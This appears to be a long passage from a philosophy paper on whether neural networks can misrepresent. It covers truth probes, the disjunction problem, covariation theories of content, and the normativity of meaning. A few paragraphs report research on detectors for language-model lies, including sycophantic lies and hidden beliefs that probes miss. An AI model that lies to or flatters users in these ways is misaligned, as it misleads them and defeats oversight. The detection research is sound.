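Later work is more favourable to truth probes in some respects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the general conclusion and suggests that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, although it counts anything better than chance as success. Transfer also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 on. On negated statements, however, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked practically every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well. The early-layer result resembles the reversed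 horse unit, because anyone who knew to reverse the probe's answers could recover the correct ones.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's truth probes with classifiers that use only the wording of a statement. On most datasets the wording classifiers scored close to chance, so the probes had found more than phrasing. In the hardest case, the probes were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones. The wording classifier got every answer wrong. The probe on a 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, and the one on a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%, which beats the wording classifier but is barely better than chance.

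In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. Some direction in the activations therefore correlates with truth across everything tested, but a probe trained on a narrow set of examples can fail to find it. Only further tests can show whether that direction also correlates with truth for other kinds of statements.

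### Whose mistake is it?

Every score in these experiments measures how well a probe's output matches a label the researcher supplied. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a study of contradiction and paradox, shows how much can depend on the researcher's choice of labels. Lee wrote 85 short texts based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a square circle and the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case came with three rewordings and a similar but coherent control. He asked Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, to classify each text as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded its activations just before it answered.

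The model gave the expected answer 55.3% of the time and labelled 58 of the 85 texts as paradoxes. A linear probe trained to separate coherent texts from all the others reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79 at layer 18. Lee kept all five versions of each case together, so no case appeared in both training and testing. Classifiers given only the length or the wording of the texts scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

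Lee nevertheless declines to say that the model represents impossibility. His categories are interpretations that he imposed on the texts, and the model tends not to separate them. He also points out that a property can be decodable even if the model's computation doesn't use it. In one of his cases, someone claims that a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. Lee grouped this case with the incoherent texts for the probe, but he concedes that it raises a question about identity and does not describe an impossible state of affairs. A probe that classified it as coherent would be scored as wrong, even though many philosophers would defend that classification.

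He trained a second probe on the same activations, using the model's eventual verdicts as labels. It reached 0.92 at layer 17, but that figure is shaky because the model called only 12 texts coherent. Where the model's verdict differs from Lee's, a probe that matches one verdict must be wrong by the other, and nothing in the activations determines which one it ought to match.

Lie detection has the same problem with more at stake. In one case study, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. That rule is sensible, but the researchers chose it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and found that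 many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. A probe that passes the conspiracy theorist's claims as true has made a mistake if it is scored against the facts, but not if it is scored against what the character believes.

If a part-of-speech probe labels the vector for "waltzes" in John's sentence "verb", the probe is wrong, but BERT may not be. The vector might mark the word as a noun in a way that the probe misclassifies, perhaps because most of the similar vectors in the probe's training set belonged to verbs. Or it might mark only that the word can serve as a verb, or BERT might have wrongly classified the word as a verb. The probe's output doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A probe can also correctly label a vector "noun" when BERT's later layers process the word as a verb.

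Measuring information case by case doesn't help. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a version of usable information for single inputs, which can be negative when a decoder would have done better without the input. When the horse unit fires at a cow at night, the best probe's probability for "not a horse" drops from 0.6 to 0.2, which gives about −1.6 bits. This negative value seems to measure misrepresentation only because the input was labelled "not a horse". If the label is "horse or cow at night", the same firing gets a positive value.

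To attribute an error to the network rather than the probe, a researcher needs evidence from outside the probe. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probes for states such as happiness and boredom with the numbers that eight language models gave when asked to rate themselves. The two often disagreed, and as they acknowledge, either could have been wrong. So they tested the probes separately by pushing activations along each probe's direction, and found that an outside judge could usually tell which way the tone of the reply had moved. They also had the models write in contrasting manners, such as happy and unhappy, and confirmed that the probe scores changed to match. These results give some reason to trust the probes over the ratings.

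In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 test models whose hidden beliefs he could verify in their written reasoning, then tried lie detectors on them. The detectors that relied on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had simply been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### One condition among several

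Probing suits the information account well because a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information that the account equates with representation. This fit reflects what probes measure, so the success of probes is not evidence that representation consists only of information. Yetman, like Harding, treats information as one of several conditions and also requires that the system use it.

The move from mutual information to accessibility strengthens the case for adding that requirement. Total information does not distinguish BERT's layers from the sentence itself, so a defender of the information account has to say which decoder counts. Choosing linear probes for convenience would make representation depend on the researcher's tools. Choosing the later layers of the same network avoids this, but then the account depends on what the network does with the state as well as on covariation.

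None of this supports the normativist account either. Probes can't detect errors by the network, but there may be no such errors to detect, only activations that researchers find easy or hard to read. Yetman, who argues that language models have representations, does not include the capacity for error among his conditions for representation. He argues that a map of Toronto with only the highways drawn correctly would serve a driver who never leaves them, so accuracy and inaccuracy do not by themselves explain success and failure. Harding keeps the condition because she wants to explain why models fail. A probe's score, however high, is compatible with both positions.

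## Why covariation seems to leave no room for error

It matters whether Harding is right to require a capacity for error, because philosophers have long used the possibility of error to argue against information accounts.

1. Whatever can represent can also misrepresent.
2. If a state's content is whatever the state covaries with, then the causes of its supposed errors belong to its content, so they are not errors.
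3. Therefore, covariation alone does not fix content.

The horse unit fires at 360 horses and 80 cows at night, and both are part of its pattern of covariation. If the whole pattern determines the unit's content, the unit means "horse or cow at night", and firing at either is correct. The unit also fires at 10 other pictures, but we can add whatever those show to its content, and then it is never wrong.

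Mutual information is also higher for the longer label. Half of the pictures show a horse or a cow at night, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given picture does. Learning whether the unit fired reduces that uncertainty to about 0.34 bits. The unit therefore carries about 0.66 bits of information about "horse or cow at night", compared with 0.44 about "horse".

This is the disjunction problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984, but Dennis Stampe had pointed out the underlying difficulty in 1977. Banning disjunctive meanings would not solve the problem, because some states may really mean "A or B". Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* notes that Fodor wanted a theory to allow for both a state that means "A or B" and a state that means only A and is false when B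 causes it.

Premise 2 needs a qualification, because the bare correlational definition does allow for error but doesn't determine which of a state's correlates is its content. The information theorist must either count every correlate, which makes error impossible, or find a rule that selects some of them. The rule can't rely on what the state means, since meaning is what the rule is supposed to explain.

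### Error, noise and silence

A mismatch between a unit and the world can be noise rather than misrepresentation. Suppose the network runs on a faulty chip that occasionally switches the unit on at random. Engineers call this noise. They can measure it without deciding what the unit means, because it is variation in the unit that the input doesn't account for. If the chip switches the unit on when the picture shows a horse, a unit that means "horse" is right by luck. Conversely, a unit that fired at every cow at night would show no noise in its response to them, but it would be wrong every time if it meant "horse".

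Silence is harder to interpret. The unit stays silent for 40 of the horses. If silence means "no horse", these are 40 errors. But silence may mean nothing, just as a blank page in a diary doesn't mean that the day was uneventful. In that case, the unit has only missed 40 horses. The counts fit both interpretations. Some states also represent nothing at all. If a unit fired at random and nothing else in the network depended on it, we would have no reason to call any of its firings right or wrong.

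The disjunction problem can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. This person has no false belief, but a theorist still has to explain why the thought is about dogs rather than about dogs-or-questions. Similarly, a question about what jockeys ride might activate a language model's vector for horses, and few people would call that an error.

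### Leaving out the abnormal cases

One rule, similar to a proposal by Stampe, is to count only what triggers the state under normal conditions. A tree's rings show its age if the weather has been normal, even though a year of terrible weather may leave no ring. For the horse unit, we could declare night abnormal and not count the cows that trigger it then.

Fodor objected that the same facts fit the content "horse in good light". He also asked why the state should have the same content in the dark as it has in good light. It covaries with both horses and cows in the dark, so we could just as well say that its content is different there.

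Dretske's 1981 book tied the rule to learning. While a teacher is training someone to recognise dogs, only dogs trigger the relevant state, so the state comes to mean "dog". After training, a fox that triggers the state produces a false belief. Fodor replied that learning has no principled end point. This objection is weaker for many neural networks than for children, because engineers often stop changing a network's weights at a definite time.

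His other objection does apply to networks. If the learner had seen a fox on the last day of training, the fox would have triggered the state, so we could say the learner had acquired a state meaning "dog or fox". Similarly, suppose the horse network's training pictures included no cows at night. If someone had added a picture of one just before training ended, the unit would probably have fired at it. We might reply that the teacher meant the network to learn about horses, but then the teacher's intention fixes the content.

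If the training pictures did include cows at night, the unit may well have fired at some of them throughout training. In that case, the probability never reached the 1 that Dretske requires, even during training. Artiga and Sebastián make a similar point in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, where they remark that the old difficulties seem to return within the learning period. Training might still matter by giving the unit a function, but that answer would no longer rest on covariation.

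### Making one link depend on another

Fodor's own solution, which he developed in 1987 and 1990, was asymmetric dependence. The idea is that foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. Applied to the unit, the theory says that firing means "horse" if

- it is a law that horses make the unit fire;
- anything else that makes it fire does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
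- this dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate because food made them salivate earlier, but salivating does not mean "food".

One attraction of this theory is that it suggests an experiment. An engineer could change the network so that the unit ignored cows at night, and check whether it still fired at horses. She could then remove the response to horses and check whether the unit still fired at cows. If removing the response to horses always removed the response to cows, but removing the response to cows left the response to horses intact, then the response to cows would depend on the response to horses in the way the theory requires.

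But she could remove the response to horses in many ways. If she made the unit insensitive to long faces and four legs, it would probably stop responding to both animals, but if she added a filter that silenced it only for horses, it would still fire at cows at night. The theory needs a reason to treat one of these changes as the relevant one. The most natural explanation of the unit's mistakes, that horses and dimly lit cows look alike, doesn't help, because it makes both links depend on a shared appearance rather than one on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering a "jade" state would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so the dependence was symmetric.

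Another objection, from Adams and Aizawa in 1994, is that a microelectrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs could. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in a neural network by writing a high value into the unit. This would work even if no horse had ever made the unit fire, so the theory's requirement fails for any network that someone can edit. A defender could stipulate that interventions don't count, but would need a reason that did not already assume what the unit means.

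### Picking the strongest link

Another approach compares the strength of the links between a state and its possible causes. *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (Usher, 2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. On a given occasion an object from another class may cause it, so a state can misrepresent. Eliasmith (2005) defends a related "statistical dependence hypothesis", but his full account of content uses more than covariation because it also depends on how later processing decodes the state.

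Usher's theory makes two comparisons. Among the possible causes, the represented one must be the most effective at producing the state. Among the system's states, the representing one must raise the probability of that cause the most. For the comparison of causes, the relevant quantity is pointwise information,

log₂ [P(fires | class) / P(fires)],

which measures how much more often the unit fires at that class than at pictures in general. Unlike mutual information, it concerns firing alone and does not average over firing and silence. The next table compares the two measures. It assumes that 300 of the 400 horses are well lit and that the unit fires at 285 of these.

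| Candidate content | Unit fires at | Pointwise information (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Cow at night | 80% | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Horse or cow at night | 88% | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Well-lit horse | 95% | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Picture that makes the unit fire | 100% | 1.15 | 0.99 |

Pointwise information is higher for "horse" than for "horse or cow at night" because the firing rate for a disjunction of separate classes is a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Usher's theory therefore avoids the original disjunction problem.

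Unfortunately, the same arithmetic gives narrower classes higher scores. "Well-lit horse" scores higher than "horse", and "well-lit horse seen from the side" might score higher than both. Any class for which the unit always fires gets the top score, including the class of exactly those pictures that make it fire. If that class were the unit's content, the unit would never be wrong. Comparing the unit's states doesn't prevent this, because firing raises the probability of a well-lit horse more than silence does.

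The theory therefore needs a list of eligible contents. In 1999 Robert Rupert restricted his own version, the best test theory, to natural kinds such as biological species. A term then refers to the kind that triggers it at the highest rate, even if another kind triggers it more often in total. On this theory our unit represents "horse" rather than "well-lit horse", since the latter is not a natural kind. But we can't tell from covariation which classes are natural kinds, and it isn't obvious that nouns or true sentences are among them. Artiga and Sebastián note that Rupert accepts any kind that a successful science finds useful, provided that the science is not itself about mental content. That might admit nouns, but also patterns of activity inside the brain or network.

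### Mimics and duplicates

Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories cannot account for some frequent errors. Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that a state in a predator's brain occurs in response to 60% of the bees and 60% of the droneflies it sees, and that 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. The state then occurs mostly in response to droneflies, but it seems to mean "bee", or at least "dangerous insect". If it meant "dronefly", we could not explain why the predator refuses to eat a harmless insect.

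They complain that such theories make content depend on how common each insect is, so that someone could change what a predator represents by killing some bees. This seems fair against theories that choose the most probable cause given the state, but it is less fair against Usher's theory, which compares how likely each cause is to produce the state. If 61% of bees and 60% of droneflies produced it, "bee" would win that comparison however many droneflies there were, and with enough droneflies, most occurrences of the state would be mistakes.

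They also raise a more damaging possibility. When mimics are common, looking like a bee protects bees less well, so bees might evolve to look less like the traditional bee. The state would then occur more reliably in response to droneflies than to bees. By Usher's rule it could no longer mean "bee", although the predator would still be avoiding droneflies because bees are dangerous.

Redundant detectors are also a problem for strongest-dependence theories. Two units in a network might both detect horses, one slightly better than the other. Since Usher requires the representing state to raise the probability of its content more than any other state does, only the better unit can represent horses. Artiga and Sebastián point out that brains routinely use such redundancy, for example when sight and hearing both track a moving object.

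The rule could be relaxed to allow near-ties. Rupert suggested that a term is truly disjunctive if two kinds trigger it at roughly equal rates and everything else triggers it much less often. The horse unit fires at 90% of horses, 80% of cows at night, and only 2% of everything else. If 90 and 80 are roughly equal, and if cows at night count as a kind at all, the unit means "horse or cow at night" and is not mistaken when it fires at a cow at night. Otherwise it means "horse" and those firings are errors. But whether a network has made 80 errors should not depend on a theorist's tolerance for near-ties.

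### Changing the pictures changes the content

The firing rates in the table depend on which pictures the researcher uses. The unit fires at 90% of horses because it fires at 95% of the well-lit ones and 75% of the rest, and three-quarters of the horses are well lit. If only one horse in ten were well lit, the rate for horses would drop to 77%, below the 80% for cows at night. If the list of eligible contents includes both, Usher's comparison of causes would then select "cow at night", even though the network is the same.

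If a theory chooses the most probable cause given the state, its result is even easier to change by altering the mix of pictures. In the original pictures, a firing makes a horse 80% likely. If the firing rates stay the same but horses make up 10% of the pictures and cows at night 40%, a firing makes a horse about 21% likely and a cow at night about 76% likely. The unit then also carries more information about cows at night (about 0.30 bits) than about horses.

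A researcher deciding which pictures should count might choose the training set, a balanced test set, or whatever people show the network after its release. Artiga and Sebastián report that Eliasmith's earlier formulation refers to "all stimulus conditions", but we would still need to know how much weight to give each condition. The training set is perhaps the best choice because it shaped the unit, but anyone who chooses it for that reason is relying on the unit's history as well as on a correlation.

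Information theory usually assumes that a source is ergodic, which roughly means that one long run of it will show the frequencies its probabilities predict. Isaac (2018) suggests that violations of this assumption could help to explain misrepresentation in natural terms. In our example, the unit's content might come from one set of frequencies, and errors might occur when the frequencies change. But this would not make the unit wrong about the cows at night in the original pictures.

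### The horse or the layer below

Horses affect the unit only through a chain of intermediate causes, including the pixels and the activations in earlier layers. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right link in such a chain the distality problem. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate it with the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Its activity probably depends more closely on activity in earlier visual areas than on faces, so a theory that says a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly seems to imply that this area represents another part of the brain.

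Artificial networks make this problem especially clear. In a network without randomness, the activations in the layer below completely determine whether the unit fires. Call the set of lower-layer patterns that make it fire C. Since horses affect the unit only through these patterns,

P(fires | horse) = P(fires | C) × P(C | horse) + P(fires | not C) × P(not C | horse).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the firing rate with C, which is 100%, and the firing rate without C, which is zero. It cannot exceed 100%, so the unit cannot be tied more closely to horses than to the layer below. The same reasoning applies when the links are imperfect, as long as C makes the unit more likely to fire.

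We could reverse the comparison and choose whatever is most probable given that the unit has fired. This could favour a distant cause over a nearer one. But "horse or cow at night" is always at least as probable as "horse", so "horse" could never be the single most probable option, and the disjunction problem would return.

Roche and Sober found this kind of trade-off on a larger scale. They examined eight basic theories that fix content using only causes and probabilities, and 240 combinations of them. To count as handling a problem, a theory only had to give the right answer under at least one suitable assignment of probabilities. Some theories handled the disjunction problem and some handled the distality problem, but none handled both. This strongly supports a revised premise 2, that bare statistics do not select ordinary contents that leave room for error. It does not rule out theories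 that add something else to the probabilities, and Roche and Sober see the result as a reason to look at those.

A popular response is to add function to covariation. The unit's function might be to detect horses, even if it covaries better with the layer below. Artiga and Sebastián favour exploring this route, but they also see a problem for information theorists. If states usually correlate best with near causes but usually represent distant ones, it is unclear how much the correlation contributes to the content.

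### Does everything that represents have to be fallible?

Premise 1 is ambiguous. It could be about each individual thought or activation, each type of state, or a system as a whole.

The claim that a representation must be able to be false does not hold for every individual thought. The thought "this thought is occurring now" is true whenever anybody has it, and so is the thought that every horse is a horse, yet both are about something. The claim also fails for types of thought, since every thought of the type "this thought is occurring now" is true. Roche and Sober accept that a theory may occasionally imply that some type of belief is never false, and object only to a theory that makes misrepresentation impossible altogether.

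That weaker premise is enough to reject an account on which a state's content includes everything it correlates with, because no state could then be in error. But researchers can't use it to test whether a single activation represents something. BERT, for example, adds to each word's vector a list of numbers that depends only on the word's position in the text. Barring a bug or a hardware fault, these numbers always match the position, but it would be odd to conclude from this that they don't represent it.

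Perlman's *Conceptual Flux* rejects the premise even in its weak form, arguing that there is content but no misrepresentation. On this view, when we say that someone has made an error, we are describing how they replace one concept with another, and we judge concepts by their usefulness rather than their truth. The horse unit would always have stood for "horse or cow at night", and retraining would have replaced this concept with a better one. The view is consistent, but it changes what we are explaining. We could still call the old concept unhelpful for sorting horses from cows, but we could not say that the unit was wrong about a particular cow. We would also still need a standard of usefulness, and somebody would have to specify what the concept should be useful for.

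There may also be representations that are always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Angela Mendelovici about a state that means "intrinsically heavy". Nothing is intrinsically heavy, since an object's weight depends on where it is, but the same sorts of object on Earth could reliably trigger the state. Someone in this state might expect a boulder to be just as hard to lift on the Moon, and the state's false content would explain why. If such a state is possible, as Mendelovici argues, it cannot represent whatever it covaries with most strongly, because the property it represents never occurs.

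### What scientists call a misrepresentation

Most philosophers who write about representation accept premise 1 in some form. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) asked whether scientists use the word that way. They recruited participants by email and online advertising, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, they analysed responses from neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

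Each participant read four short descriptions of brain experiments. They used a seven-point scale, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", to rate whether the brain's response represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. The experiments varied in ways that philosophers would expect to matter.

| What the description varied or added | Result for neuroscientists and psychologists |
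|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area responded to faces | Little difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces; the effect for neuroscientists was not significant |
| The area merely correlated with faces, or also played a role in a wider network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
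| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | On average, both groups declined to call the response a misrepresentation |

Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call the response to the house a misrepresentation, but the scientists were more reluctant than the philosophers to call it an error. The scientists' average answers clustered around "neither agree nor disagree" when they were asked whether a brain response represented anything, although they readily agreed that the brain responded to the stimulus or carried information about it. Yet a very large majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations.

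Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept may be too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which cannot misrepresent. That interpretation is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. A neuroscientist who reads that a brain area responded to a house once might well suspect noise, and one who doubts that the area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresents a house. So the survey doesn't show that scientists believe in infallible representations. It is more direct evidence that readers can't assume a neuroscientist who writes "represents" has a standard of correctness in mind.

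### Similar activations in different models

Some machine learning researchers also infer content from covariation, on a large scale. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As neural networks get larger and better, the activations of different models appear to become more alike, even when one model processes text and another processes images. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models are all approximating the structure of the same underlying reality.

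The evidence comes from a measure called kernel alignment. Researchers give both models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions. Within each model, they calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The models are aligned if the pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. The measure does not directly compare an activation with what it is supposed to represent.

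Landau and Keren argue that alignment therefore cannot solve the disjunction problem. Suppose two image models both give cows at night activations similar to those they give horses. Both models could represent "horse or cow at night", or both could represent horses and mistake cows at night for them. Their alignment is the same in either case. It can also stay the same when one model's activations are reversed. The similarity between two inputs is calculated by multiplying their activations and adding up the results, so it does not change if every activation in a layer changes sign.

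Landau and Keren still allow a more modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to inferring from similar activations what the models represent or what reality is like. To support that inference, researchers would have to study what the activations do in particular tasks and how later parts of the model use them.

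Some of the alignment may not be real. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) prove that larger models have more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared. More modest, local similarities remained, which they call "Aristotelian" rather than Platonic.

Landau and Keren take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but the two problems need different solutions. A better statistical control can expose a correlation that arose by chance. No such control would rule out the horse unit's response to cows at night, because that correlation is not due to chance.

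## What a standard of correctness is

The horse unit is wrong about a cow at night only if its firing has a correctness condition that the cow doesn't meet. Philosophers who insist on such conditions often call representation "normative", which can sound as if a neural network had duties. The word covers at least three claims, and people can accept some of them without the others:

- a representation can be correct or incorrect;
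- something in the system or its history makes it so;
- the system ought to represent things correctly.

A correctness condition only divides possible situations into two groups. If a unit's firing means "horse", pictures of horses fall in one group and all other pictures in the other. This division doesn't imply that the unit should fire only for pictures of horses.

A researcher building a dataset for a truth probe needs false sentences as well as true ones. If she types "Rome is the capital of France" in the column for falsehoods, the sentence is incorrect, but she has done what she ought to do. She would make a mistake by typing a true sentence there, even though the sentence would be correct. The duty to be truthful plausibly covers only assertions, and she isn't asserting these sentences. If so, the duty comes from the act of asserting, whereas a sentence has its correctness condition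 whether or not anyone asserts it.

### Does meaning tell anyone what to do?

The modern argument about "ought" began with Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", an invented operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition all along. A dispositionalist answers that she is disposed to say "125". In a passage quoted in *The Normativity of Content* (Boghossian 2003), Kripke objects that this describes only what she will say, whereas if she means addition, she *should* say "125".

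Boghossian defended a similar view in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) sets out his argument roughly as follows.

1. If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. Therefore, she ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

The conclusion is too strong, because nobody can call every green thing green. A weaker version states that she ought to apply the word *only if* the thing is green. But Bykvist and Hattiangadi pointed out that this doesn't forbid anything. If the thing is red, it follows only that she has no duty to call it green, and she may still be free to. Whiting therefore replaced "ought" with "may". On this version, she may call a thing green if and only if it is green. She is then forbidden to call a red thing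 green, but has no duty to call every green thing green.

Whiting's version is more plausible, but it still depends on the inference from "correct" to a rule about conduct. Hattiangadi (*Oughts and Thoughts*, 2007) and Glüer and Wikforss (*Against Content Normativity*, 2009) reject that inference. They accept that meaningful words have correctness conditions, but hold that "correct" merely classifies uses, as "true" and "false" do. Glüer and Wikforss call the link between content and correctness conditions "by itself normatively innocent".

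Some normativists reply that when we say a pianist played the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly, we seem to mean both that she played certain notes and that those notes are the ones that make a performance of this piece correct. Calling a use of "green" correct may likewise add something to calling it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry co-written by Glüer and Wikforss responds that both notions of correctness count the same uses of "green" as correct. The normativist still has to show why a theory of meaning needs the extra "ought".

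Hattiangadi also argues that the supposed obligation disappears when nobody wants the truth. If neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether a thing is green, she seems to have no duty to describe it correctly. Whiting says she still breaks a rule if she describes it incorrectly, though not a very serious one. But many facts give us reasons to act once we add a desire. Rain gives a person who wants to stay dry a reason to take a coat, but this doesn't make the weather normative.

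By 2003, Boghossian had given up the claim about language, because a person who means addition by "+" can knowingly assert a false sum, but he kept it for belief. He argues that we ought to believe that the climber George Mallory reached the summit of Everest only if he did, whatever we want, and that anyone who fails to see this doesn't understand what a belief is. Glüer and Wikforss object that such a rule can't guide anyone. To apply it, we would already need a view about whether Mallory reached the summit, and following the rule would then mean keeping that view.

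Even if belief comes with an "ought", that "ought" may not come from the belief's content. Imagining or hoping that Mallory reached the summit has the same content as believing it, but is not a mistake if he didn't. Boghossian tries to meet this difficulty by arguing that we understand content only through its role in belief. His argument is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody has shown that BERT's vector at "waltzes" is a belief. Even if the vector has content, a rule about beliefs may not apply to it.

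### A standard without obligations

The argument from error doesn't depend on settling any of this. As the Stanford entry points out, a theory that makes mistakes impossible fails for that reason, whether or not anyone has a duty to avoid them. A normativist about representation, in the sense that matters for networks, can therefore say that the horse unit is wrong when it responds to a cow, while denying that the network has any obligations. But she still has to explain what gives the unit its correctness condition.

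She can even use the word "ought" harmlessly. The entry describes a proposal by Jarvis on which a map ought to show the world correctly because its makers designed it to. This "ought" applies to the map and is not an instruction to anyone. If the horse unit's function is to detect horses, then in this sense it ought to fire in response to them, but this only restates its function.

Some philosophers think that rules create content, much as the rules of chess create castling. If a system must intend to follow a rule before its states can have content, this view leads to a regress, because the intention also has content and would need its own rule. A rule might instead apply regardless of anyone's attitudes, as a law applies to citizens who have never accepted it. An activation vector doesn't intend anything, so only this kind of rule could apply to it. We would then need to know why the rule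 for the vector is "fire at horses" and not, for example, "fire at horses and at cows at night".

### Wrong by whose lights?

Suppose an online encyclopedia gives the wrong date for a battle. The error depends on people reading the marks on the screen as English words and numerals. Without them, nothing about the patterns of light on the screen or the server that sends out the page would count as a mistake. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes this point about Wikipedia, which it describes as misrepresenting only "via us".

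Suppose a monkey jumps for a branch that looks two metres away but is really three, and falls. Monkeys presumably misjudged distances long before anyone studied them. Many philosophers want a theory of representation to account for errors like this one as errors by the system's own lights, meaning that the standard of correctness comes from facts about the monkey rather than from an observer's verdict. The monkey doesn't have to notice its error or have any idea of what an error is.

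One reason to want a standard that doesn't depend on observers is that observers have thoughts too. If every state got its content from an interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on. A monkey that jumps for a branch and falls has clearly failed by a standard that doesn't depend on us, since it was trying to reach the branch. But it takes more argument to show that a particular state inside the monkey was false. Its visual system may have estimated the distance correctly while its legs pushed too weakly. A determined defender of disjunctive contents could also say that the visual state meant "two metres away, or three metres away in this light", which would make the state true.

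The dialogue applies the distinction to a language model that outputs "the earth is flat". The sentence is false by our standard, but if flat-earth writing is what most often follows the prompt in the training text, the model may have done very well at predicting the next word. Anyone who calls the output an error needs to say which standard it fails to meet. Success at predicting words also doesn't by itself establish what any state inside the model is supposed to represent.

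### A thermometer with a shifted scale

A thermometer makes it easier to compare the main positions. Suppose its glass tube has slipped against the printed scale, so that every reading is 5°C too high. As with the reversed horse unit, the mutual information between the liquid's height and the temperature hasn't changed, so nothing is wrong on the bare information account.

But the reading is wrong, because people use the numerals to stand for degrees Celsius. If the scale had shifted so that every reading was 273.15 higher than the temperature in Celsius, and somebody had printed a K at the top, the thermometer would be correct, because its readings would be in kelvins. We couldn't tell by studying the liquid whether a shift was a fault or a change of units.

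Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) argues that having conditions of accuracy, which he calls veridicality conditions, is part of what makes something a representation. His main argument comes from the science of perception. A small branch nearby and a larger one further off can produce the same image on the retina. Psychologists ask how the visual system estimates the distance, why the estimate is usually right, and why some illusions make it wrong. These questions make sense only if visual states can be accurate or inaccurate.

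Burge also thinks that much simpler sensors don't represent anything. He looks for perceptual constancies, the capacities to pick out the same size, shape or colour as sensory stimulation changes. The thermometer has none. The liquid's expansion with heat explains everything it does, and calling its height accurate or inaccurate wouldn't add to the explanation. On Burge's view, the "25" is false only because of how people use the scale, whereas the monkey itself is mistaken about the branch.

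Burge also separates accuracy from usefulness. A rabbit that mistakes every shadow for a hawk may live longer as a result, but it is still wrong about the shadows. The standard of accuracy applies to the rabbit's perception whether or not the rabbit can recognise that standard or try to meet it, so Burge can speak of norms without implying that rabbits have duties.

It isn't clear whether a network would pass this test. The horse unit fires at most horses in both good and bad light, which looks a little like a constancy, but a unit could do this by responding to a patch of texture that horses happen to share. Burge also doesn't try to reduce representation to something simpler, so his account won't satisfy anyone who wants to know what makes a state about distance in the first place.

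Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), agree that content requires the possibility of being true or false, but they conclude that basic perception and action have no content. They argue that covariation is never enough for a claim that things are a certain way, so a scientific account of the mind must either explain where the claim comes from or do without content. They think that content begins with language and other shared practices.

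The thermometer suits Hutto and Myin's view well. The liquid covaries with the temperature and has no content, while the numerals have content because of a shared practice, and the slip has misaligned the two. The monkey is a harder case for them, because they can say that it responded to the branch and missed, but not that its visual system represented the branch as two metres away. Burge would answer that this gives up the best explanation of why the monkey jumped short. Hutto and Myin's argument is strong against anyone who simply equates covariation with content, but less strong against someone who adds a further ingredient, as teleosemantics does with function. They argue, however, that function isn't enough either.

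### Egan's two kinds of content

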